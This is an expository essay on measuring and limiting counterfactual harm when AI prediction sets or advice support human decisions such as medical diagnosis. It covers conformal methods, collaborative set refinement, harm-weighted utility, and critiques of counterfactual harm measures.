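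The simulations in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* show how much accuracy depends on the strategy a person uses to choose from the list. One simulated person always recognises the true answer if the list contains it, and another picks from the list at random. With four answers on the list, including the true one, the first is always right and the second is right a quarter of the time. If a doctor who would have been right alone relied on the list so heavily that she guessed among the four, the system would harm her in three out of four such cases, and Step 2 would count none of them.

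Real people probably fall between these two extremes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lists three experimental studies in which prediction sets helped human decision makers, but adds that the practical impact of these methods still lags behind their development.

Straitouri and colleagues call for tests in real fields such as medical diagnosis, where cost may be an obstacle. The study of 2,751 members of the public, who earned £9 an hour, cost £7,150. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez expect a study of that size with doctors to cost much more. A hospital could start with a smaller study that covers only the thresholds it is considering.

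## Systems that respond to the person's own answer

A prediction set can leave out a right answer partly because the classifier builds it without knowing what the person thinks. A system could ask her first. Sima Noorani, Shayan Kiyani, George Pappas and Hamed Hassani propose a method for this in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*. The person writes down a set of answers she considers possible, and the system then removes some of them and adds others. It has to meet two requirements:

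- When the person's set contains the true answer, the system may drop it in at most a share ε of cases.
- When the person's set lacks the true answer, the system must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of cases.

Write S for the person's set, C for the final set and y for the true answer:

**P(y not in C, given y in S) ≤ ε**

**P(y in C, given y not in S) ≥ 1 − δ**

A final set listing every possible answer would meet both requirements but help nobody, so the designer looks for sets that meet them with the fewest answers on average.

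Suppose a doctor's own set contains the true diagnosis in 85% of cases. If ε is 5%, the system may drop the true diagnosis in up to 5% of those cases, or 4.25% of all cases. If 1 − δ is 70%, it must add the true diagnosis in at least 70% of the other 15%, or 10.5% of all cases. The final set therefore contains the true diagnosis in at least 85 − 4.25 + 10.5 = 91.25% of cases. The 5% corresponds to a conditional harm rate and the 4.25% to a harm rate, but both describe the set rather than the doctor's decision.

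### Why the smallest sets need two thresholds

Suppose the designer knew the probability that each answer was correct in every case. Including any answer makes a set longer by one, but a more probable answer is more likely to be the correct one. If the system kept one of the doctor's answers that had a 10% probability and dropped another, in a different case, that had a 30% probability, swapping the two would make the sets include the correct answer more often without making them longer on average. The best rule allows no such improvement, so it must keep all of her answers above some cut-off probability and drop the rest.

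The same reasoning gives a cut-off for the answers she didn't propose. The two cut-offs can differ because the first requirement covers only cases where her set contains the truth, and the second covers only the others. In the proof, each requirement has its own weight, and an answer belongs in the set if its probability times the relevant weight is at least 1, the penalty for adding one more answer.

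In practice, a classifier's scores stand in for the unknown probabilities. With thresholds b and a, the rule is:

- keep an answer the person proposed if its score is at least 1 − b
- add an answer she didn't propose if its score is at least 1 − a

For example, a doctor looks at a rash and proposes eczema and psoriasis. The classifier scores ringworm 0.50, eczema 0.30, rosacea 0.12 and psoriasis 0.05. If b is 0.9 and a is 0.6, her diagnoses need a score of at least 0.1 to stay in the set, and others need at least 0.4 to be added. The final set is eczema and ringworm. Rosacea is left out, but the system would have kept it if she had proposed it.

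### Setting the thresholds and adjusting them

The designer chooses the thresholds using past cases with known true answers and the sets people proposed for them. Suppose 850 of 1,000 past sets contain the true answer. The designer uses these 850 cases to choose b. With ε at 5%, the system may remove the true answer in up to 41 of them, because (41 + 1)/(850 + 1) is just under 5%. The added 1 is the same correction as in conformal risk control. The designer uses the other 150 cases to choose a. With a recovery target of 70%, the system may fail to add the true answer in up to 44 of them.

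The guarantee is about the sets, so it needs no monotonicity assumption about how people choose from them. But new cases, and the sets people propose for them, must resemble those in the archive. This could fail if people learn which cases the system handles well and change what they propose.

An online version adjusts the thresholds after each case, once the true answer is known. If the person's set contained the truth, only b changes:

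- if the system dropped the truth, b rises by η(1 − ε)
- if the system kept it, b falls by ηε

The designer chooses the step size η. With η = 0.1 and ε = 5%, b rises by 0.095 each time the system drops a correct answer that was in the person's set, and falls by 0.005 each time the system keeps one. One loss balances 19 successes, so the loss rate settles at one in 20. The other threshold changes in the same way when the person's set lacked the correct answer.

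This works no matter how the cases or the person's habits change, as long as the scores stay between 0 and 1. At this step size, the loss rate is guaranteed to be within 1.1 percentage points of 5% after 1,000 cases in which the person had the truth. A larger step adapts faster but makes the sets vary more in length. The guarantee covers only the average over time. If a new scanner causes a run of lost diagnoses, the system compensates with longer sets for later patients, which doesn't help the earlier ones.

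### Tests on photographs and diagnoses

The researchers tested the method on ImageNet16H, the noisy photographs described earlier, and on DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. The table shows how often each set contained the correct answer and how many answers it had on average. The last column is for a system that doesn't use the person's set and targets about the same coverage as the combined set.

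| Test | Person's set | Combined set | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisiest photographs, one answer | 72.5%, 1.00 | 88.2%, 1.36 | 88.3%, 1.48 |
| Noisiest photographs, two answers | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 90.7%, 1.65 |
| Clearer photographs, one answer | 92.6%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 97.6%, 2.27 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-4o, one answer | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-5, one answer | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
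| Diagnoses with GPT-5, two answers | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

In these tests ε was between 1% and 5%, and the recovery target was between 45% and 80%. (The paper's tables label the recovery target δ, but the coverage figures fit only if it is 1 − δ. An appendix also attributes the last row to GPT-5-mini.)

When people proposed two answers and the program was accurate, the combined sets were shorter and contained the right answer more often. With a weaker program, the sets still contained the right answer more often, but they were longer. In the online tests, the adjusted thresholds kept results close to their targets when the photographs became clearer, when people began proposing three answers instead of two, and when the patients became older, while fixed thresholds let the results drift away from the targets.

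Nobody used the system in any of these tests. For photographs, the "person's set" was the most common answers among several people, and for patients it came from a rule-based diagnostic program. The results show that the system can combine two sources of information efficiently, but not that a doctor who received the combined set would make better decisions.

### When did the person have the answer?

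*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, by the same four researchers, extends the method to conversation. In each round the person gives a set of answers and a message, and the system replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop. A language model writes the messages, and the algorithm controls only the system's sets.

A person's set can change during a conversation, so the designer must decide when the person counts as having had the correct answer. The researchers offer three rules: the correct answer is in the person's set now, it has been there for two rounds in a row, or it has ever been there. Harm occurs if, in any round, the person meets the chosen rule but the system's set lacks the correct answer.

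Suppose that the patient has ringworm and the doctor proposes these sets:

| Round | Doctor's set | Now | Twice running | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eczema, ringworm | applies | – | applies |
| 2 | eczema, ringworm | applies | applies | applies |
| 3 | eczema, psoriasis | – | – | applies |

If the system leaves out ringworm only in round 1, this counts as harm under "now" and "ever" but not under "twice running". Leaving it out only in round 2 is harm under all three rules, and leaving it out only in round 3 is harm only under "ever".

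The "twice running" rule has a serious weakness because it never applies if the doctor drops ringworm as soon as the system's first reply leaves it out, even though the system may have led her to abandon the right answer. "Ever" gives the most protection but can keep answers on the list after she has rejected them for good reasons. A designer who cares about counterfactual harm might prefer a fourth rule, which the framework permits. It would apply if the truth was in her first set, the only set that comes before the system's replies about the case.

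The limit ε is also defined differently here, as a share of all cases rather than only those where the person had the correct answer. If she has the correct answer in 60% of cases, a 5% limit allows the system to lose it in 8.3% of those cases.

### A simulated physician and 50 people

Both experiments used the "now" rule. In the first, one language model played a physician who knew a patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and another played an adviser with other clinical evidence. The physician maintained a set of two diagnoses over up to six rounds. It abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the researchers loosened the harm limit, and it found more of the diagnoses it had missed when they required the adviser to recover more of them. These results are weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the simulated physician in its prompt that the adviser's suggestions were well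 informed and that it should not "stubbornly repeat" its previous answer.

In the second experiment, 50 people each estimated the number of shapes in 20 cluttered images. They saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had analysed a degraded copy of the image then showed them its own set of numbers. The participants saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, received another set and gave a final range. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the system.

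| Version | Limit on losing the person's right answer | Limit on failing to supply a missed answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

People changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often with version B than with version A, and from a wrong answer to a right one more often with A than with C. The comparisons are small, with only about 17 people per version, but random assignment makes them the study's best evidence that the limits affect decisions.

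With version A, people who began with the right number in their range abandoned it in 5.1% of trials in which the AI kept it and in 35.3% of those in which the AI dropped it. With version B, people who began without the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied it and in 6.4% when it didn't. The AI's errors were not randomly assigned to trials, so part of each difference may arise because the AI erred on images that were also harder for people. The study also had no group that took a second look without the AI, so it can't show how many people would have kept the right number alone.

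### What stays in the set and what the person chooses

The guarantee limits how often the right answer disappears from the system's set, not how often the person ends up wrong. If the AI drops the right answer in 5% of the trials in which people start with it, and people respond as they did with Version A in the experiment, they would abandon it after an AI error, possibly because of the error, in 0.05 × 35.3% = 1.8% of these trials. They would abandon it in another 0.95 × 5.1% = 4.8% even though the AI had kept it. Nearly three quarters of the losses would therefore fall outside the guarantee. Some of these would probably have occurred on a second look without the AI, but others may be due to a long set or a persuasive message. The guarantee can also overstate harm, since almost two thirds of people kept the right answer after the AI had dropped it.

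In the earlier paper, the researchers acknowledge that they measure harm in the refined set, whereas Straitouri and colleagues measure it in the person's later decision.

The person's own set is also a poor baseline once the system has influenced it. By round 3, the doctor in the example no longer proposes ringworm, so under the "now" rule the system can leave it out without this counting as harm, even if its earlier replies are why she dropped it. The same can happen across cases without any conversation. A doctor who learns that the system usually supplies rare diagnoses may stop listing them. A rare diagnosis she used to list then counts as one she missed, so the system's failure to supply it counts against the generous allowance δ instead of the strict limit ε. The online version keeps both rates near their targets even as her skill falls, so the decline can't be detected from the rates.

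A hospital could check for this by occasionally asking doctors for a set and a final decision on cases where they know no system will respond.

### Limiting harmful actions

A set of possible diagnoses can contain the right one and still lead to the wrong treatment. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* therefore limits harmful actions. Before looking at the results, the designer lists the severe diagnoses and the actions that would be harmful for them, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up. The paper measures harm as the share of truly severe cases for which the system selects one of these actions.

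This measure is not counterfactual, because the study had no human decision maker and no unaided baseline. The measure counts a melanoma sent to routine follow-up even if a doctor would have made the same mistake. If a hospital followed the system's actions, the measure would be an upper limit on the share of severe cases that these actions harm compared with a doctor alone. It does not measure harm to patients without a severe disease, such as an unnecessary biopsy.

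The method adds a penalty for choosing a harmful action when the classifier considers a severe disease likely. On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, this reduced harmful actions from 4.68% to 0.54% of severe cases. The average cost of the chosen actions, using costs that experts specified, rose from 0.39 to 1.18. Always choosing the safest action would have raised it to 2.94. Most of the increase under the method therefore probably came from decisions about patients who needed less treatment.

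The study also shows how much evidence a strict limit requires. The researchers tested many candidate rules at once and corrected for the chance that one would pass by luck. With this correction, they could certify a 5% limit for the X-rays and for skin images overall, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma. The system made no errors on the 42 test cases of this cancer, but the data were compatible with an error rate of up to 21.6%. To certify a 1% limit for the X-rays, the researchers would have needed at least 1,233 severe cases without a single error, but had only 366.

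### Withholding or delaying advice

Simpler measures may also reduce harm, such as withholding the system's answer when its confidence is low. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this on cases that a program had passed to people, on which the program alone did no better than chance. People were right in 57.8% of these cases when they saw its prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. By the bounds described earlier, the predictions turned at least 2.4% of the decisions from right to wrong, ignoring sampling error. Telling people that the program had passed the case to them raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%.

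But advice can also help when the AI is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions where its top answer was right and by 5.3 points on the other 76, though the second gain could be due to chance. The overall gain was about 10 points. The researchers interpret the difference between the gains as a sign of overreliance. However, accuracy didn't fall where the AI's top answer was wrong, so the averages give no evidence that the advice misled people on balance. Showing two answers may be safer than showing one because it shows that the AI is unsure, and because the second answer may be right.

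Another option is to show the advice only after the person has answered. The courtroom and risk-prediction experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether this order improves final decisions. It does let people tell the system how sure they are of their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right. A designer could therefore show doubtful advice only to people who are unsure. This would protect confident right answers but leave confident mistakes uncorrected. The study did not test such a rule.

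A pause after an AI's recommendation can help by giving people time to examine it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), some people who trusted an AI highly had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. They relied on the AI less when it was wrong, and their decisions became more accurate. People with low trust were instead shown a ten-second message before the recommendation, saying that the AI was "thinking", and this had no clear benefit.

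### Giving the whole case to the person or the system

A hospital could also let the system decide the cases in which it is confident and leave the rest to doctors without advice. Advice can't mislead anyone under this arrangement. Harm is still possible in the automated cases, because a doctor might have been right where the system is wrong, but the limit is easy to calculate:

**H ≤ share of cases automated × system's error rate on those cases**

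If the system decides 60% of cases and is wrong in 2% of those, it harms at most 1.2% of all cases. This limit doesn't depend on how people respond to advice, but the hospital must check that the error rate stays at 2% on new cases.

Withholding the AI's advice on uncertain cases may reduce accuracy very little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. People gave the AI too little weight when it was confident, so automating those cases improved accuracy. On the remaining cases, the best design showed people the AI's estimate, but its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a design that showed them nothing. In this task, designers could therefore have ruled out misleading advice on the uncertain cases with almost no loss of accuracy. Marginal Revolution's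 *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a similar conclusion from a study of radiologists, that the best arrangement rarely involves a human assisted by AI.

These designs maximise accuracy rather than minimise harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, full automation would be almost as accurate as the best mixture of people and AI. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to involve people, even if they would have been right in some cases that the model gets wrong.

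Keeping people's judgements independent of the AI doesn't necessarily reduce harm either. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Neither person sees the AI's answer. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer and colonoscopy images, the tie-break procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

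The AI contradicted a wrong first judgement in about 21% of cases and a right one in about 13%. People who received advice adopted it in 34% of the former and resisted it in 80% of the latter. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the former, but with the first person in only 47% of the latter. Multiplying these figures gives rough rates, with the first person alone as the baseline:

| | Harm rate | Rescue rate | Accuracy gain (points) |
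|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives advice | 2.6% | 7.1% | 4.5 |
| Second person breaks ties | 6.9% | 14.9% | 8.0 |

The tie-break procedure corrects about twice as many wrong answers as advice does, but it also overturns more than twice as many right ones. People who have already answered tend to keep their answer, whether it is right or wrong. The second person in a tie-break has no earlier answer to defend and often makes the same mistake as the AI, perhaps because the same cases are difficult for both.

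## How much harm should count against average accuracy

Anyone choosing between advice and the tie-break procedure has to decide how much a harmed case should count beyond its effect on the average.

Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases alone. System A brings her to 88% and harms nobody. System C brings her to 90% by rescuing 16% of cases and harming 6%. One way to compare the two is to subtract a penalty for harm:

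**score = accuracy − w × H**

When the harm weight w is 0, only average accuracy counts, and system C scores 2 points higher than system A. A scores 88 at any weight and C scores 90 − 6w, so A scores higher once w exceeds one third.

Average accuracy already counts each harmed case once, as an error, and w is a penalty on top of that. Because the accuracy gain is R − H,

**score − unaided accuracy = R − (1 + w) × H**

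With w = 1, one harmed case cancels two rescues. A hospital can choose its own w by deciding how many rescues would justify one harmed case, then subtracting 1.

Dividing a system's accuracy gain by its harm rate gives the break-even weight, at which the system is no better than the person alone.

| | Accuracy gain (points) | Harm rate | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8.0 | 0% | none |
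| System B | 8.0 | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| System C | 10.0 | 6.0% | 1.7 |
| Study of ear images | 26.0 | 3.5% | about 7 |
| Study of Barrett's oesophagus | 5.8 | 3.0% | 1.9 |

In the last two rows, every change from right to wrong counts as harm, so the true break-even weights may be higher. The same division can be used to compare two systems. The tie-break procedure gained 3.5 points more than advice but harmed an additional 4.3% of cases, so it is better only if w is below about 0.8.

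If harm is given a weight, a large enough gain can make up for any amount of it, but a harm limit doesn't allow this. With a limit of 5%, a hospital would have to reject system C even if it corrected all of the person's errors and brought her accuracy to 94%.

### Reasons to give harm extra weight

Richens and colleagues propose a general version of this score, called harm-penalised utility. It is the utility of an outcome minus w times the harm. Their formula for harm depends on the default action.

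Alice's investment, which returns $100 on average, shows how this penalty differs from a penalty for risk. Her assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make the trade that adds $10, or cancel the investment and return $80.

An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. The usual remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty for variance. Suppose the penalty is 0.004 times the variance, which is 10,000:

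- leaving the investment alone scores 100 − 40 = 60
- the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70
- cancelling scores 80

The assistant cancels, although the trade would make Alice $10 better off whatever the market did. Richens and colleagues show that no variance penalty leads the assistant to choose the trade. The penalty counts all of the uncertainty against the assistant, though most of it comes from the market. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's average return, and it chooses the trade if w is large enough.

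But the harm weight w has to reach about 12 before the assistant stops multiplying the investment by 20, because each further multiple adds $100 to the average return and $8.33 to the expected harm. Someone who weighed harm two or three times as heavily as benefit would still let the assistant take the gamble, so a harm weight doesn't replace a limit on risk.

The second example suggests that harm can be greatly reduced with little loss of average benefit. It uses a model of how symptom relief depends on the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and compares each dose with no drug. The dose with the greatest average relief was 19.3 mg a day. With w = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the average relief halved the harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

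This happens because the relief curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a slightly lower dose reduces relief only a little, while harm falls steadily. Adjusting the threshold of a prediction set may similarly reduce harm with little loss of accuracy if accuracy has a smooth peak. The drug figures assume that the random part of a patient's result would be the same at every dose, which no trial can check. They are also relative to the harm at the most effective dose, so they don't show how large that harm was.

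A designer could seek the same protection without counterfactuals by penalising deaths differently for each treatment, but those penalties could favour the wrong treatment if conditions changed. In the example of the two treatments, the score could deduct more for a death after treatment 2, which sometimes kills, than for a death after treatment 1, which never does. If the drugs or the patients then changed so that treatment 1 became the one that killed, the larger deduction for treatment 2 would steer doctors towards the harmful drug.

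Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call an action strictly harmful if another action does at least as well on average with less harm. Under mild conditions, for any score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will give a strictly harmful action the top score, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions. Harm-penalised utility never gives a strictly harmful action the top score, as long as the weight on harm, w, is above zero.

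In the drug example, a penalty for variance favours lower doses, which are also less harmful. But if outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and higher doses reduce this variation, the penalty favours doses that are both less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average relief.

The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. It also compares ordinary scores with one that can be calculated only with the correct structural causal model of the new conditions. An agent that retrained on data alone would not have that model, so it could not calculate the harm it was supposed to avoid. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone how much harm its internal model predicts, so watching the agent would not reveal the problem.

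### The case for counting only expected outcomes

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor should choose whichever treatment gives the patient the best chance of recovery, given what she knows about the patient. If she follows this rule with many patients, more of them recover than under any other rule based on the same information.

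They criticize a method by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl that estimates how many patients a treatment would save and how many it would harm. In one of Mueller and Pearl's examples, a trial finds that 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. But records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it suggest that the drug harms many men and no women.

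| | Rescued | Harmed | Rise in recovery (points) | Rescued − 3 × harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 0% | 28 | 28 |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 28 | −14 |

Suppose a doctor treats a group only if the drug rescues more than three times as many patients as it harms, which corresponds to w = 2. She treats the women but not the men, so 21% of the men recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anyone could consider this ethical.

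The figures for men come from comparing the trial with the records. In the records, 70% of men took the drug, and those who took it and recovered made up 49% of all men. The recovery rate among men given the drug in the trial was also 49%, so men who preferred to go without the drug would never recover with it. By the same reasoning, men who wanted the drug would never recover without it.

If that is true, the doctor can do better than treating every man or none. She can ask each man what he would choose and follow his answer, and 70% will recover. Finding out whom a treatment harms is valuable here even with no harm weight, because it leads to better decisions on average. Likewise, with the old scanner, switching the system off both reduced harm and raised accuracy.

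Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone should combine a trial with such records, because the patients may differ. They cite an arthritis trial with two nearly identical parts, in which patients who took the same drug had different results in the two parts.

Dawid and Senn's ethical argument doesn't apply when two options are equally good on average, because choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2, or system A over system B, doesn't reduce the expected number of recoveries or right answers. But they would still object that nobody can observe the difference in harm. They think it is meaningful to talk about what would have happened to a patient only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics fully determine the future.

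Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out similar objections, although they say they promote neither side. If the outcome is death and policymakers give harm extra weight, more people will generally die. Policymakers might reply that some deaths are worse than others, but nobody can tell whether a given patient died because of the treatment or would have died anyway, so nobody can check directly whether the policy achieved its aim.

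Sarvet and Stensrud also define harm without counterfactuals. **Interventionist harm** occurs when a patient receives a treatment with a lower expected utility than the alternative, given the patient's known characteristics. By this definition, system C harms nobody unless it lowers accuracy in a recognisable group of cases. They think this definition is closer to medical practice. If trials show that two drugs are equally good, a doctor who prescribes either one meets the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better with the other.

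### Russian roulette and the overlap of two outcomes

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raise another objection, using an example that *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes and answers. A person must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, and the results are independent. Compared with the first gun, the second saves 1/6 × 6/7 = 14.3% of players and kills another 5/6 × 1/7 = 11.9%, who would have survived the first. If harm counts double, the second gun scores 14.3 − 2 × 11.9 = −9.5, so the rule recommends the first gun, even though it is more likely to kill.

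A harm weight can produce the same absurd result in decision support. Between two unaided readings, the person described earlier changed from wrong to right in 16% of cases and from right to wrong in another 16%. If a researcher attributed these changes to a system that did nothing, any positive w would make the system look worse than no system. The weight therefore makes sense only for harm beyond this ordinary variation.

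Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can lead to a reasonable choice in another setting. Suppose 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest if the judge imposed bail and 83% if the judge released them. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of arrestees and causes the rearrest of 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm by coercion might prefer release.

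This reply is only partly convincing, because a judge could reach the same decision without counterfactuals by counting bail as a cost to the arrestee. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility function with a high enough cost would also favour the first gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil had argued that giving harm extra weight violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. In a more general reply, Koch and colleagues prove that the axioms hold if people have preferences about the whole situation, including what would have happened under the other options. The violations appear only when an analyst considers actual outcomes alone. The proof shows that weighting harm can be rational, but it doesn't show that harm should have extra weight or how to measure it.

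Measuring harm remains a serious problem. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier result by Koch and Imai that trial data determine a counterfactual score only if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. A penalty for harm does not have this form, because it applies only to the combination "right alone and wrong with the system". With only two options, any score that has this form ranks them in the same order as some ordinary score. So if a hospital deciding whether to switch a system on gives harm a separate weight, it can't calculate the score from a trial without further assumptions.

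The hospital can still use the range of possible harm rates. Suppose it knows only that accuracy is 80% without a system and 88% with it, and it chooses w = 1. The harm rate is between 0 and 12%, so the system's score is between 76 and 88, compared with 80 for the person alone. If the hospital goes by the worst possible score, it rejects the system. If it wants to minimise its largest possible regret, it accepts the system, because it could lose up to 8 points by rejecting it but only 4 by accepting it. Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing between such rules is another subjective decision, which an analyst who looks only at expected outcomes doesn't have to make.

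Their objection has less force for some kinds of decision support. When a person must choose from a list that lacks the true answer, she will be wrong, so her unaided answer is enough to show whether the list harmed her. If a program decides cases alone, a hospital can record the program's answer and a doctor's answer to the same case. In both situations, harm can be counted from observed cases. The objection still applies to advice that a person may reject and to lists that contain the true answer.

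### Three treatments that beat one another in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem that would remain even if harm were easy to measure. They add a third option to their hypothetical tuberculosis trial. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have the latent disease (4) |
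| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop a highly resistant form (2) | 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form (3) | 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Suppose doctors replace one treatment with another whenever the new one benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and worse for the rest, so doctors adopt them. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so doctors switch again. But weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. By following the rule at each step, the doctors have reached a treatment that, under the same rule, they should abandon for no treatment.

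The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts for no more than avoiding side effects. Giving each outcome a utility and comparing averages removes the circle, but the ranking then depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud give two scales that respect the order of the six outcomes.

| | Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
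|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Second scale | 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics are best on the first scale and worst on the second, so relying on expected outcomes avoids the circle but still requires a value judgement.

The circle can't arise under this rule when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The rescue rate minus the harm rate is the accuracy gain, so a new system is accepted only if it is at least as accurate as the old one. If B is more accurate than A and C is more accurate than B, then C is more accurate than A. But many diagnoses have graded outcomes: a doctor can identify a melanoma, order a biopsy for the wrong reason, or send the patient home. An analyst who counted only how many patients did better or worse could then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.

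The formula used by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures the size of each gain and loss. Suppose a hospital accepts a new system only if its benefit is at least (1 + w) times its harm. Each change then raises expected utility by at least w times the harm, so a series of changes can't leave the hospital with a worse system than it started with.

Another way to remove the circle is to compare every option with the same baseline and give each a single total. Koch and colleagues make a similar reply to Sawant and Stensrud, that someone choosing one of three treatments should score all three together instead of solving three separate problems. But if the analyst only counts patients, the choice of baseline decides the winner. Scoring each treatment by the share it benefits minus the share it harms gives these rankings, apart from possible ties:

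| Baseline | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | strong | none | weak |
| Strong antibiotics | weak | strong | none |
| Weak antibiotics | none | weak | strong |

A fixed baseline makes the ranking consistent, but the analyst still has to justify the baseline.

### Harm across successive updates

A hospital that compares each version of a system only with the one before can miss harm that adds up across versions. Suppose the first version harms 10 of 1,000 cases. An update leaves those 10 wrong and adds errors in another 10 that the person would have got right alone and did get right with the first version. Each step meets a harm limit of 1%, but the second version harms 20 cases, or 2%, compared with the person alone.

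The total can't be higher than the sum of the steps. If a case is right alone and wrong with the second version, there are two possibilities. Either it was already wrong with the first version, so the first step harmed it, or it was right with the first version, so the second step did. Hence

**H(alone → version 2) ≤ H(alone → version 1) + H(version 1 → version 2)**

The same reasoning applies to any number of updates and to graded outcomes. If ten successive updates each cause harm in at most 1% of cases, the harm rate compared with the person deciding alone could reach 10%, even if average accuracy rose every time.

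The total harm compared with having no system is often lower than the sum of the harms from each update. An update may correct cases that an earlier version harmed, or it may lose cases that the earlier version got right but the person would have got wrong alone. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the first version corrects 80 that people would have got wrong alone and harms none. The second version loses 20 of those corrections but adds 60 new ones. Accuracy rises by 4 points and nobody is worse off than without a system, but the update harms 2% of cases compared with the first version, so a 1% limit on harm from each update would block it.

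Comparing only with the previous version can also make the hospital's choice depend on which version it installed first. If two versions are equally accurate but make different errors, switching in either direction would harm some cases, so with any positive w the hospital would keep the version it already has.

A hospital that wants to limit harm relative to a person deciding alone should test every version of the system on the same archive of unaided decisions. It can separately report harm relative to the previous version.

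### Whether it matters who caused an error

A patient who knows nothing special about her own case has a reason to prefer system C, because it gives her a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis, compared with 88% for system A. For every 1,000 patients, choosing A means 20 more wrong diagnoses, but the system harms 60 fewer patients. Giving harm a positive weight makes sense only if the cause of an error matters as well as the error itself.

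The traditional reason for giving harm extra weight is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. According to Sarvet and Stensrud, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang build this idea into a utility function that assigns a greater loss to treating a patient whom the treatment kills than to withholding treatment from a patient it would have saved. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a patient dies in either case. The difference depends on regarding treatment as doing something and withholding it as merely letting things happen.

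The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is weaker for decision support than for drugs. Without a drug, the disease kills the patient, but without a decision support system, a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis, and the same hospital is responsible for both the doctor and the system. The distinction matters more for the company that sells the system, which bears some responsibility for misleading a doctor but none for the mistakes she would have made alone.

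Patients could also object if the harm fell on a particular group, such as those whose images come from an old scanner, because that group would lose accuracy so that others could gain it. But the hospital could detect this by comparing accuracy within the group, and it would count as interventionist harm. The hospital could then switch the system off for that group without adopting a harm weight. The weight makes a difference only when nobody can tell in advance which patients the system will harm. All patients then face the same odds, and choosing A over C gives each a lower chance of a right diagnosis.

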